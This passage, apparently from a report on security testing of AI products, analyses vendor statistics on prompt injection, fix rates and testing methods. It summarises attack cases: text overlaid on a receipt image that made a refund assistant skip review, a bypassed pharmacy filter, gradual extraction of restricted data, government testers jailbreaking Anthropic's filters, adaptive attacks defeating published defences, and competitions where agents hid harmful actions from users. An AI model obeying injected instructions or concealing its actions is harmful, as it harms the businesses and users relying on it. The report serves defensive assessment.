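| BreachLock | Share of findings rated critical or high | 12.7% | Lower for every other kind of test |

Cobalt and BreachLock appear to measure the same thing, yet Cobalt's figure for AI products is two and a half times as high. Its customers might have worse products, or its testers might give harsher ratings. The firms may also count findings differently. BreachLock reported 531,770 findings, about 107 per test, while CyberCX reported roughly 70,000, about nine per test. BreachLock explains that tests of large internal networks produce very high counts because the same weak encryption settings turn up on many machines. If a tester reports an expired certificate on 80 machines as 80 findings instead of one, the share of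 serious findings falls even though the network is no safer.

### What the percentages leave open

A higher share of high-risk findings also doesn't necessarily mean more high-risk flaws per product. Suppose testers find 100 flaws in a web application and rate 12 high risk, then find 25 in an AI assistant and rate 8 high risk. The shares are 12% and 32%, the same as Cobalt's, but the assistant has fewer high-risk flaws. A chat assistant may just have fewer trivial flaws to report than a large website.

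CyberCX's measure avoids this problem because it counts tests instead of findings, but it depends on how long each test lasts. If a tester has a 15% chance of finding a severe flaw each day, a two-day test will find one 28% of the time and a four-day test 48% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that a difference in test length could produce nearly the same gap between web applications and AI products even if both were equally secure. CyberCX's announcement does not give the length of its AI tests or the number it carried out. If there were 40, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%.

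AI products also look less unusual when compared with some of the other systems CyberCX tests. Shadow AI Watch reports that 78% of CyberCX's assessments of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on many office networks, had a severe finding. Another third-party summary, *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), lists rates of 71% for internal networks and 58% for programs installed on a user's own computer. It also lists a rate of 24.3% for web applications in 2025 alone, which would slightly widen the gap between them and AI products.

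All three datasets cover only organisations that paid for tests. Shadow AI Watch suggests that organisations that don't commission tests probably have more severe flaws, since they are likely to spend less on security generally. That is plausible, but a company with ten AI products may pay to test only the one that worries it most, which would make tested products less secure than average.

Comparing AI products with web applications is also difficult because many companies have tested their websites every year for a decade and fixed much of what the testers found, while an AI assistant may never have been tested before. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security staff in early 2025, only 66% said their organisations regularly assessed the security of products built on generative AI. Finding out whether AI itself makes products less secure would require comparing first tests of AI products with first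 tests of ordinary software of the same age and size.

Inexperience could still explain the problem, although Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) argues that it can't because the 32% figure was the same in two consecutive years. The 2026 data cover five years and the previous report covered AI tests from 2022 to early 2025, so many of the same tests are probably in both. The figure would therefore be similar even if the newest products had improved a good deal. Customers also fixed only 38% of their high-risk AI findings, so later tests may have reported some of the same flaws again.

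Finally, these firms earn money when companies worry about AI security. They choose which comparisons to publish, and none of them has an incentive to look hard for an ordinary explanation of the results, such as longer tests. That is no reason to think they invented the numbers, and Cobalt's use of an outside analyst is some reassurance.

### Old flaws and new ones

Many of the flaws in AI products are ordinary web flaws. In Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI applications, SQL injection was the most common finding, at 19.4%, and stored cross-site scripting accounted for 9.7%. Prompt injection made up 11.5%. Another 14.5% were insecure output handling, where the application uses the model's output without checking that it is safe. If a shop displays its assistant's replies as web page code, an attacker can get the assistant to write a script that runs in an employee's browser.

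Cobalt's 2026 figures are very different, with prompt injection now far ahead of every other type listed. The post gives a frequency and a severity for each type, and the severity appears to be the share of findings that testers rated high risk. Cobalt does not give the underlying counts, but the smallest total that fits all of the percentages is 402 findings.

| Flaw | Share of AI findings | Share rated high risk | Counts that fit |
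|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 52 of 151 |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 10 of 41 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% | 7 of 25 |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 6 of 16 |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 1 of 2 |

Excessive agency means that a model has more power to act than its task requires, as with the refund account that had no limits. Cobalt describes insecure plugins and model theft as rare but catastrophic. That may be true, but if these counts are right, the 50% severity rate depends on a single finding. The figure for prompt injection is much more reliable, and testers rated only about a third of those findings high risk.

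Prompt injection may have become more common between the two reports, or testers may have improved at finding it. The lists also differ in what they include. The 2026 post's breakdown names no ordinary web flaws, but about 41% of the findings fall outside the types it lists, and the post warns that AI applications are still open to SQL injection. The breakdown therefore does not show that developers have stopped writing unsafe database queries.

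BreachLock found at least one flaw from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in every AI application it tested. The list includes problems such as false answers, which may not help an attacker, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. BreachLock's *Security by the Numbers* (2026) puts prompt injection at 28% and excessive agency at 15%. It describes the 28% as a share of tested applications in one place and as the figure for the most common finding in another. If 28% is a share of applications, testers did not report prompt injection in nearly three-quarters of them.

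Broken access control is a decades-old flaw that made up 27% of BreachLock's high and critical findings in web applications. AI applications can have it in a new form. An ordinary application checks a customer's identity in its own code. According to Shadow AI Watch, CyberCX's testers found AI applications that left this check to the model and put the customer's identity and permissions in the text the model reads. A tester could replace those details by typing a message in plain English.

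The same kind of flaw can be trivial in one product and serious in another. Cobalt describes a test in which prompt injection got an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction, a subject unsuitable for its students. Cobalt treats this as a safety problem that could damage the company's reputation, and mentions no access to the company's systems or data. In a fraud detection system, testers used prompt injection to extract customers' personal details and the database's structure. Testers who rate every prompt injection as high risk will produce alarming statistics that are less useful than ratings based on what an attacker could gain.

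Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a case very similar to that of the invented shop. A retailer's application let customers upload a photo of a receipt, used AI to check the purchase and issued refunds automatically, except for doubtful requests, which went to a person. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the AI approved the refund immediately, skipping the manual review. An attacker could do the same without access to the retailer's computers.

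Kroll also tested an online pharmacy's assistant, which answered questions using drug information sheets. A filter screened each question and blocked suspected attacks, but the testers got past it and made the assistant give false drug information. Cobalt describes a financial analysis tool that refused direct requests for restricted data but supplied it when a tester approached the subject in small steps. A checklist of known attack phrases would probably have missed this, since each message was harmless by itself.

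These cases are anonymous and come from the firms that did the testing, so outsiders can't check them. They are good evidence that such flaws exist in real products, but they can't show how common the flaws are.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two independent tests of the same product can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben each test the refund assistant with the same scope and access, without seeing each other's reports. Ana finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, with 6 in common. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws.

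Ben found 6 of Ana's 20 flaws, or 30%. If he found the same share of all the flaws in the product, his 15 findings are 30% of the total, so the total is about 50:

total flaws ≈ Ana's findings × Ben's findings ÷ findings in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Ana found 6 of the 15 flaws that Ben found, so her detection rate is 40%. She found 20 flaws in all, which implies a total of about 50. Together they found 29, or 58%, so about 21 remain unseen. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

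The estimate is very imprecise when the overlap is small. With 5 findings in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 60, and with 7 it would be 43. The approximate 95% range for the total is from the 29 flaws already found to about 67. The shop can conclude that some flaws probably remain, but it shouldn't report "21 undiscovered vulnerabilities" to its board.

The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both testers find the factory password, and neither may find a refund error that occurs only when two requests arrive in the same second. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, 10 easy and 90 hard, and each tester finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 18 flaws, 9 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 9 = 36, nearly two-thirds below the true total. When testers have similar skills, it is safest to treat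 the estimate as a minimum.

Testers with different skills can also make the estimate too high. If Ana attacks only the model and Ben attacks only the database, they may share almost no findings, and the formula will give an enormous total even if each has found nearly everything in their own area. If they share no findings, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. False findings also inflate the total. If 4 of Ana's 20 findings are wrong and Ben reported none of those 4, removing them lowers the estimate from 50 to 40.

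Deciding whether two findings are the same is especially hard for AI products. Ana might write one entry reporting that the assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, while Ben writes five, one for each wording that worked. Before calculating anything, the shop should merge findings that the same repair would fix. Ben should also start from a fresh copy with none of Ana's findings repaired, since he can't rediscover a flaw that is gone.

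The findings of the professionals who tested the university network also overlapped little, and even the most productive tester found only 27% of the flaws the group found. If the group missed any flaws, that tester's true detection rate was even lower. A small product would probably be easier to cover than a network of thousands of machines.

Hiring two full teams for every release would be expensive. The shop could instead ask two testers to spend a day each on the refund function alone, where a missed flaw costs the most. If their reports share few findings, the shop should keep testing that function.

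### Different methods find different flaws

Changing the method can reveal more than adding a tester who uses the same one. In *One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), Austin and Williams tried four methods on two electronic health record systems. In systematic manual testing, a person works through a written plan of attacks, while in exploratory testing the person follows their own judgement. An automated attack tool sends malicious requests to the running program, and a static analysis tool scans the source code without running it.

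No single method found every type of flaw. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing rule about who may see a record. Static analysis found the most coding errors. The automated attack tool found the most flaws per hour.

Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on another open-source medical records system in *Do I Really Need All This Work to Find Vulnerabilities?* (2022). Static analysis found the most flaws, but exploratory testing by people found more severe ones. Each method found flaws that all the others missed. The manual methods found flaws about as fast as the automated tools or faster, which contradicts the earlier result on speed. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the software, the tools and the people, but combining methods helped in both studies.

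Neither study tested an AI product, but the results should apply to the ordinary software that makes up much of one. A company that pays people to attack its assistant through the chat window but never scans the source code will probably miss coding errors that a tool could find cheaply. A code scan can't show whether the model follows a hidden instruction, because that flaw isn't in the code.

### Flaws that stayed for years

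Paradox.ai makes the chatbot that McDonald's restaurants use to screen job applicants. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to its administration system with "123456" as both username and password. They could then open other applicants' records by changing a number in a request. They estimated that up to 64 million records were exposed.

Paradox.ai said the login belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that the company should have closed. Any outside test since then could have found the account if its scope included the login page. Both flaws, an easily guessed password and broken access control, were very familiar types. A tester who only tried to trick the chatbot would have missed them.

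The other case is Lilli, the AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that its AI agent had broken into Lilli's database through SQL injection. The application handled the values in a request safely but copied the field names straight into the query. A developer who had learned to use placeholders for values could easily overlook this flaw.

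CodeWall claimed that Lilli had been in use for over two years and that McKinsey's internal scanners had not found the SQL injection flaw. McKinsey said it fixed the problem within hours and found no evidence of unauthorised access to confidential client information. The case is evidence that scanners can miss SQL injection, which they are supposed to be good at finding. It is weaker evidence about penetration tests, because a scan is much shallower than an attack by people. CodeWall also sells AI-run testing, so it had a reason to stress what older tools missed.

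The page for SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems, gives more direct evidence of missed flaws. Testers describe returning to systems that a skilled person had tested the year before, using AI to search the source code, and finding five critical flaws on the first day. They call such results commonplace. The page is promotional, which may color the account. Some of the flaws may also have been new, since developers had a year to add them, and the earlier tester may not have had the source code. Still, new code alone seems unlikely to explain five critical flaws found in one day.

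### Does AI-run testing find more?

The university experiment is the best direct comparison of AI and human testers on a live system. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid findings, four fewer than the most productive professional. Several other AI agents did worse than most of the people. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

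The agent didn't have a higher detection rate than the best person, but it could still raise the rate of a mixed team. Even a mediocre agent is worth adding if it finds flaws that people miss, as another person often does. It can also run many searches at once and doesn't get bored when checking many machines. However, the agents in the experiment produced more false reports than the professionals did and had trouble with programs that could only be used through a graphical interface.

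Mozilla's experience with Firefox is stronger evidence that newer models find flaws that earlier checks missed, because bugs that had been there for years can't have come from new code. But Mozilla had the full source code and engineers who knew it thoroughly, which an outside firm attacking a customer's product may not have.

Testing firms now rely on AI too. Kroll uses its own language models to write attacks on its customers' models, and it stresses that the surrounding tools must check the results and remove false alarms. In CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), Liam O'Shannessy says the company uses AI in many parts of its work but that people still do some things better. This makes "human" and "AI" tests harder to compare, because a buyer in 2026 is probably getting some of both. Using AI could also affect the yearly statistics, since better tools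 can raise the number of findings.

Buyers are more doubtful about testing without people. In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 78% of security teams surveyed said automated tools had missed real flaws. According to Cobalt, only 9% were open to fully autonomous testing, down 20 percentage points from a year earlier, while 47% preferred to automate tests of less important systems and use people for critical ones.

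These answers are weak evidence about detection rates. Every method misses flaws, so a fair survey would also ask how many teams human testers had failed. "Automated tools" can mean a scanner that sends one fixed message or an agent that plans an attack over several hours. Cobalt is right that a tool limited to single messages can't find an attack that takes ten, but an AI agent can hold a conversation. Cobalt also sells human-led tests, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

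False findings are a more immediate problem. Testers quoted in ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* complained that AI tools had reported exploits and vulnerabilities that didn't exist, so they had to check even the genuine results more carefully. This checking can cancel out the time saved. If an agent submits 100 reports and 55 are valid, the rate for the weaker ARTEMIS configuration, someone has to investigate 45 false ones, which would take more than a working week at an hour each.

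A company can measure an AI agent's detection rate by having it test an old version of the company's product. Suppose outside testers found 12 confirmed flaws last year. The company sets up a copy of that version, gives the agent the same access the testers had and withholds their report. If the agent finds 9 of the 12, it has detected 75% of the flaws the testers found. Any other real flaws it finds are ones the testers missed. Its detection rate for all flaws is probably lower than 75%, since the flaws people found are likely to be the easier ones. The company can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

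Such a trial should include mistakes in business rules, which the testers interviewed for ITPro named as AI's biggest weakness. One said that the tools could identify SQL injection but struggled with rules such as limiting a discount coupon to one use per customer. Code that accepts the coupon twice has no technical fault, so a tool needs information about what the shop intended. Refunds present the same problem, and the shop can make the test easier for both people and AI by writing down who may receive a refund, how much, and for which orders.

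## Are the reported flaws fixed, and do teams make fewer afterwards?

Companies that pay for a penetration test of an AI product leave most of the serious findings unfixed, according to the testing firm Cobalt. Its customers had fixed 21% of these findings in its 2025 report and 38% in its 2026 report. The most detailed evidence on whether developers then introduce fewer new flaws comes from a study of one ordinary software team. That team fixed nearly everything the testers reported, but went on working much as before.

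### How many findings do companies fix?

AI products had the lowest repair rate of any product type in both reports. In 2026, Cobalt's customers fixed 77% of the reported flaws in programming interfaces (which programs use to send one another requests), twice the share they fixed in AI products.

Published figures conflict on how far AI products lag behind the average. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) reports that customers fixed 69% of serious findings across all products, and 48% of findings of any severity. But Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, writes in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that the 2025 report put the share for high-risk findings at only about half, and that the new data hardly changed it. Cyentia Institute's summary of the 2026 report gives a similar figure, 52%, but describes it as covering all findings. AI products were about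 12 percentage points behind the average in 2026 if Baker's description is right, and 31 points behind if the 69% still holds.

Baker reports that the median organisation fixed 86% of its high-risk findings, although customers together fixed only about half. This can happen when the organisations with the most findings fix the smallest share. Suppose six companies have 10 findings each and fix 9, while four companies have 60 each and fix 24. Together they have fixed 150 of 300 findings, or 50%, but the median company has fixed 90%. If Cobalt pools its AI findings in the same way, a typical company with an AI product may fix well over 38% of its AI findings.

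The age of the findings also affects the fix rate. A flaw reported last week counts as unfixed even if a developer is already working on it. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* estimates that customers take 104 days to fix half of their serious findings. If they kept fixing half of the remainder every 104 days, they would have fixed 18% of the findings reported a month ago and 91% of those reported a year ago. Cobalt began testing AI products only in 2022, so its AI findings are probably newer on average than its web findings. That would lower the AI fix rate even if companies fixed both kinds of flaw equally fast.

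### Slower repairs, or more of them?

Cobalt's customers took 19 days to fix a serious AI finding according to its 2025 report, and 36 days according to its 2026 report. Both figures include only findings that customers fixed, so a company that fixed one easy flaw in a day and ignored 99 others would have an average repair time of one day. The increase therefore may not mean that customers got worse at fixing flaws.

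Suppose testers report 100 serious flaws. Developers fix the 21 easiest in an average of 19 days and leave the rest. If they then fix 17 more in an average of 57 days, the average for all 38 rises to 36 days, even though no repair became slower and the product has 17 fewer serious flaws.

Cobalt interprets its figures to mean that customers began with the easy repairs and have now started on flaws that need a redesign, help from a supplier or a retrained model. This is plausible, but Cobalt offers no count of easy and hard repairs to support it.

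The passage of time could also explain both increases. The 2025 data ended early that year, so a flaw reported in December 2024 would count as fixed only if it was repaired within a few weeks. A year later, a repair that took six months would also count. The share fixed and the average repair time would both rise even if companies worked the same way as before. Cobalt also calls the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report and a median in a later post, and the two can differ considerably when a few repairs take months.

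The half-life, which is the time customers need to fix half of all the findings in a group, is more informative than the usual repair time because it takes unfixed findings into account. For serious findings, the half-life is 104 days, about twice the usual repair time of 50 days that Cobalt gives. For findings of any severity, the half-life is 3.2 years, compared with a usual repair time of 67 days.

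Cobalt points out that flaws found by code analysis have a half-life of 252 days in data from the security company Veracode, more than twice that of serious penetration test findings. But the Veracode figure seems to include minor flaws. If it does, it is fairer to compare it with the 3.2-year half-life of all penetration test findings, and by that comparison flaws found by code analysis are fixed much faster. A half-life for AI findings alone would show more clearly than the 36-day figure whether companies are getting better at fixing them.

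### Why do findings stay open?

Some flaws in AI products have no complete fix. Others may need changes to a model that the company rents from a supplier, and the supplier may have more urgent work. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low AI repair rate largely to flaws inside models, which customers often can't fix themselves.

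This can't be the whole explanation. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting made up 29% of Cobalt's AI findings in 2024, and a company can fix both in its own code. If they made up the same share of serious findings, customers who fixed only 21% of serious findings must have left some of these flaws open. The two percentages cover slightly different periods, so this is only a rough check.

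Lack of skill and time probably accounts for some of the rest. Ollmann writes in Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* that companies often bring in their security teams only when a product is nearly finished, then press them to approve it. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 36% of security staff said that demand for generative AI had outpaced their team's ability to manage its security.

A company may also decide to accept the risk. This can be sensible if, for example, a customer can make the refund assistant write a rude reply that nobody else will see, but it is harder to defend if a stranger can empty the refund account. According to Cobalt, companies make some of these trade-offs without realising it. A company that has weighed a flaw and recorded its reasons is in a better position than one that has forgotten the report, but a resolution rate doesn't distinguish between them.

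The rate can also be a misleading measure of whether customers are safer. If the shop limits refunds to the original card, a thief no longer gains anything from the attack, but the finding may stay open because the assistant still follows orders hidden in emails. Another shop might add the testers' exact wording to a filter and mark the finding as fixed, even though a rephrased order would still get through.

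### One team, a test and a workshop

Türpe and colleagues spent a year following a 37-member team at a large software company. The team worked in seven groups across Asia, Europe and North America on a web dashboard for analysing business processes. They used Scrum, in which small groups organise their own tasks while managers decide which features matter most to the business. They had plenty of experience with software but little with security. Only one of the 15 people who answered the first questionnaire considered himself a security expert.

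The company hired outside consultants, who spent two months attacking the product and reviewing its code. They reported 56 vulnerabilities, rating 24 critical and 14 high on a four-step scale. These included code injection, broken encryption and access control failures. The consultants sorted the flaws into 22 categories from a standard catalogue, an average of two or three flaws per category.

The consultants entered the flaws in the system the developers used to track their other work, but over the next month, before the security workshop, the team fixed only 4% of them, or about two. Twelve people answered a second questionnaire during that month. Eight had not looked at the consultants' results, and only one said that his group had discussed them.

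Of the 37 team members, 23 attended the three-day workshop. The consultant gave a talk on why security matters, led hacking exercises and finished with a group contest. Over the next two months, the team fixed about 77% of the flaws, or roughly 43. The remaining 11 or so took the team more than four months, but it eventually resolved almost all of them.

This repair rate is much higher than the average for Cobalt's customers. The team may have been unusually willing, and it knew that researchers were watching. If the workshop prompted the repairs, rather than the release cycle, it may have done so by giving people who had ignored the list a reason to read it.

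### More awareness, the same routine

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 members of the team and the consultant. Many developers said the main result was greater awareness, and some called the workshop an eye-opener. But they could not name any specific change in their daily work. They also could not name a security expert on the team or anyone in charge of the product's security.

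The team's documents support these answers. One group had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as one to consider whether a new feature might have introduced vulnerabilities. The researchers found no other new security material in the internal wiki, which the team used heavily for everything else. The meeting minutes covered how to coordinate the repairs, but not how to look for similar flaws in other parts of the product.

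Türpe and colleagues attribute this to how the company organised and rewarded work. Managers and developers talked about features and release dates. Managers saw security as a general quality that each group should look after, and they believed training was enough to achieve it. They didn't expect customers to notice security, so it never appeared on the list of features. Developers got no extra time for security work and expected no credit for it; one said, "if we did not do it, nobody would notice."

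The reported flaws were an exception because each had a visible entry in the tracking system, and managers wanted to reduce the number of open entries. Once that number had fallen, nobody had a reason to raise security again during ordinary planning.

The workshop's content may have contributed. The consultant explained attacks well but rarely joined the developers' discussions about how to fix flaws or organise security work. By contrast, the course for the twelve developers who built systems with an AI model focused on where each protection belongs.

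*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of the effects of such a consultancy. The developers dealt with the vulnerabilities in what the researchers call a "stabilization routine", while work on new features continued unchanged. The developers agreed that something needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it, so a simple lack of awareness is unlikely to explain why feature work stayed the same.

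The problem may be common among teams that use Scrum. In *Managing security work in scrum*, Türpe and Poller (2017) argue that Scrum works best for requirements that someone has stated explicitly, but that people often take security for granted. A customer will ask for faster refunds, but rarely for protection against strangers claiming them. Türpe and Poller add that bug fixing and quality checks alone can't meet the need for security.

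Companies that build AI products may face the same conflict between security and features. In the survey behind Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), 52% of security leaders said they were under pressure to support speed at the expense of security. The dashboard study covered only one team, so it can't show how often companies behave this way, and the dashboard, as described, contained no AI model. The study also had no comparison team, and everyone went through the same test and workshop in the same order, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

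The study's most important limit is that nobody counted the flaws the team introduced afterwards. A developer who remembered the workshop might have written safer database queries without changing a checklist or mentioning it in an interview. The study is good evidence that the team's procedures stayed the same, but weaker evidence that its developers kept making the same mistakes.

If developers kept adding flaws at the same rate after a test, new flaws would soon replace the ones they had fixed. In the invented example used earlier, testers find 12 of the refund assistant's 40 flaws. Suppose the shop fixes all 12 immediately, but its developers add 10 new flaws a year. The assistant will have 40 flaws again after about 14 months, though without the test it would have had about 52.

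### Do the same weaknesses come back?

A second outside test of the same product can help show whether a team learned from the first, but only if someone sorts the findings. Suppose the shop's first test produced 12 findings and a second, a year later, also produces 12. They might break down as follows.

| Finding in the second test | Invented number | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw from the first report that is still there | 4 | Nobody repaired it, or the repair failed |
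| A flaw that developers repaired and later brought back | 1 | No automatic check protected the repair |
| The same kind of flaw elsewhere in old code | 3 | Developers repaired only the reported example |
| The same kind of flaw in new code | 2 | Developers still make the mistake |
| A different kind of flaw | 2 | A new feature, or a tester with other skills |

The total hasn't changed, but only two of the 12 findings are direct evidence that developers are still making the same mistake. The shop needs better follow-up for the first four and a wider search for the three in old code. To tell old code from new, it needs the version history, which records when developers wrote each line.

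Cobalt's data give only indirect evidence on whether teams learn to avoid flaws. High-risk findings made up 13% of all findings in the 2025 report and 12% in the 2026 report. If a team learned to avoid every kind of flaw equally, it would have fewer findings but the same high-risk share. The two reports also cover many of the same tests.

The fastest tenth of organisations fixed half of their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. Yet Cyentia Institute reports that both groups started with about the same share of high-risk findings. Organisations that repair quickly therefore don't seem to start with much less severe findings, though they could still have fewer findings in total.

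By contrast, Cobalt's *Financial Services Industry Strong at Prevention But Weak at Vulnerability Remediation* (2025) reports that financial companies have one of the lowest rates of serious findings but are among the slowest to fix them, resolving 66.7%. Cobalt (2025) describes healthcare organisations similarly. Preventing flaws and repairing them seem to be partly separate skills, so a company that improves one won't necessarily improve the other.

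### What makes repair more likely?

Severity is one of the clearest influences on whether a flaw gets fixed. In the 2025 data, customers fixed 69% of serious findings but only 48% of findings overall. Prioritizing serious flaws is reasonable, although minor ones can be dangerous in combination.

Cyentia Institute found that large organisations were slower to resolve serious findings, with a median of 61 days for those with more than 5,000 employees and 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. In a small company, the person who reads the report may also have written the code. The dashboard team also had difficulty fixing flaws that involved several components, because a repair in one place could break the product elsewhere.

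In the same report, the median time to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024. If Cyentia grouped findings by the year testers reported them, part of this drop may not be real, because the data ended in early 2025, too soon to include slow repairs of flaws reported in 2024. The share of findings that customers resolved at all hardly changed over the years.

Cobalt's strongest claim is for continuous testing programmes. Cyentia Institute's 2026 report with the company puts the rate of resolving critical findings in under three days at 45% for organisations that treat testing as a continuous programme and 10% for those that test mainly to satisfy a rule. Teams that test all year probably have people and procedures ready to handle findings, while teams that test once a year may have to interrupt other work.

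But this comparison probably relies on survey answers, because organisations described their approach to testing in the survey. The survey was double-blind, which would make it hard to match answers to actual test results. Companies with more money and better engineers may also be more likely both to test continuously and to fix flaws quickly. Cobalt sells continuous testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

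Survey answers about repair deserve particular caution because they can depend on who is asked. When Cobalt asked whether organisations consistently met their own deadlines for fixing flaws, 57% of executives said yes, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed. Setting a deadline is evidently not enough if executives don't know that their staff are missing it. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that the median organisation took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for seven.

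In the dashboard study, the team fixed flaws that were on its normal work list and that managers were counting, but neglected security work that was neither listed nor counted. Counting can encourage the wrong repairs, however, because fixing ten trivial flaws lowers the total more than redesigning one dangerous function. Managers could avoid this by separately tracking high-risk flaws and how long each has been open.

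Türpe and colleagues suggest changing what happens after the repairs by training managers as well as developers, making security visible to the people who plan the product, and having testers advise on how the organisation handles security. They also note that the team had no "security buddy", a specialist who argues for security when features compete for time. Their workshop, which trained developers to attack software, cannot fill that role by itself.

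The shop could make one person responsible for the refund assistant's security and let that person delay a release. When testers report an SQL injection flaw in the order lookup, that person would set a deadline for fixing it, have someone search the rest of the code for queries built the same way, and add the testers' attack to the automatic checks that run before every release. If a developer later undoes the repair by mistake, the checks will detect the flaw before release.

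## When the flaw lies in the model, does testing and retraining make attacks fail?

Several recent models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors did on the same tests. But no developer has shown that a model can withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack, and many published defences have failed when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Retraining a model can make successful attacks rarer, but a company gets a firmer guarantee by limiting what a manipulated model can do.

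### Four repairs for the refund assistant

Suppose testers report that one of their hidden instructions worked in 12 of 300 emails. The shop can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter, ask its supplier to retrain the model, or remove a permission.

Rewriting the system prompt takes minutes, but an order to ignore instructions in emails is only more text, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead. A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that blocks suspicious incoming emails or outgoing replies. In retraining, the developer shows the model examples of attacks with the right responses, which makes it less likely to obey similar attacks. All three repairs depend on a model reacting correctly to the attacker's text, so a new kind of wording may get past them.

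Removing a permission, such as the refund function's ability to pay a new card, works however an attack is worded, but a customer whose card has expired will need help from an employee. Microsoft has developed a more general version of this defense called FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, uses information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection. In information-flow control, ordinary code tracks which data came from an untrusted source and restricts what the system may do with it.

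Developers can also patch a single attack or redesign the defence it got past. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both. Testers from two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), got harmful text past Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack. The article gives no attack success rates from before or after either repair, so outsiders can't tell how much the redesign helped.

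### Passing a fixed test

A company usually checks a repair by repeating the attacks that worked before. Suppose a new filter blocks all 50 attacks in the company's collection and 90% of new wordings. The filter passes the test, yet an attacker who tries 20 new wordings has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better.

The best evidence on this problem comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr's team, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method to suit each defence and refined their attempts based on how the system responded. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

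| Repair | Defence | Attacks that succeeded after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Retraining | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The two prompt defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. MELON instead runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still attempts the same actions, MELON attributes them to an instruction in the email or document. The attackers often succeeded against MELON even before they knew about this check.

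Readers can't use these percentages to rank the repairs, because the tests used different tasks and models. The percentages also overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they gave their automated attack access to the filters' confidence scores. Someone emailing the refund assistant would see only its replies, and the shop might block the sender after a few suspicious messages. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

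The 12 defences changed the prompt, retrained the model, filtered its input or output, or ran a hidden check. None worked by removing permissions, so the study is not evidence against doing that.

It does give a reason to include people in a retest. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. However, the competition had more than 500 participants, and an outside firm might send the shop two people. Automated attackers may also have improved since 2025.

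### Thousands of attackers

Public competitions resemble the attacks a popular product faces more closely than a fixed test does, because participants can see what fails and try something else. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded across 44 simulated workplaces. Participants repeatedly got every model to break every rule they were asked to target.

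Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This matters for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, because those emails can carry indirect attacks. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so the shop can't assume that a more expensive model will solve the problem.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

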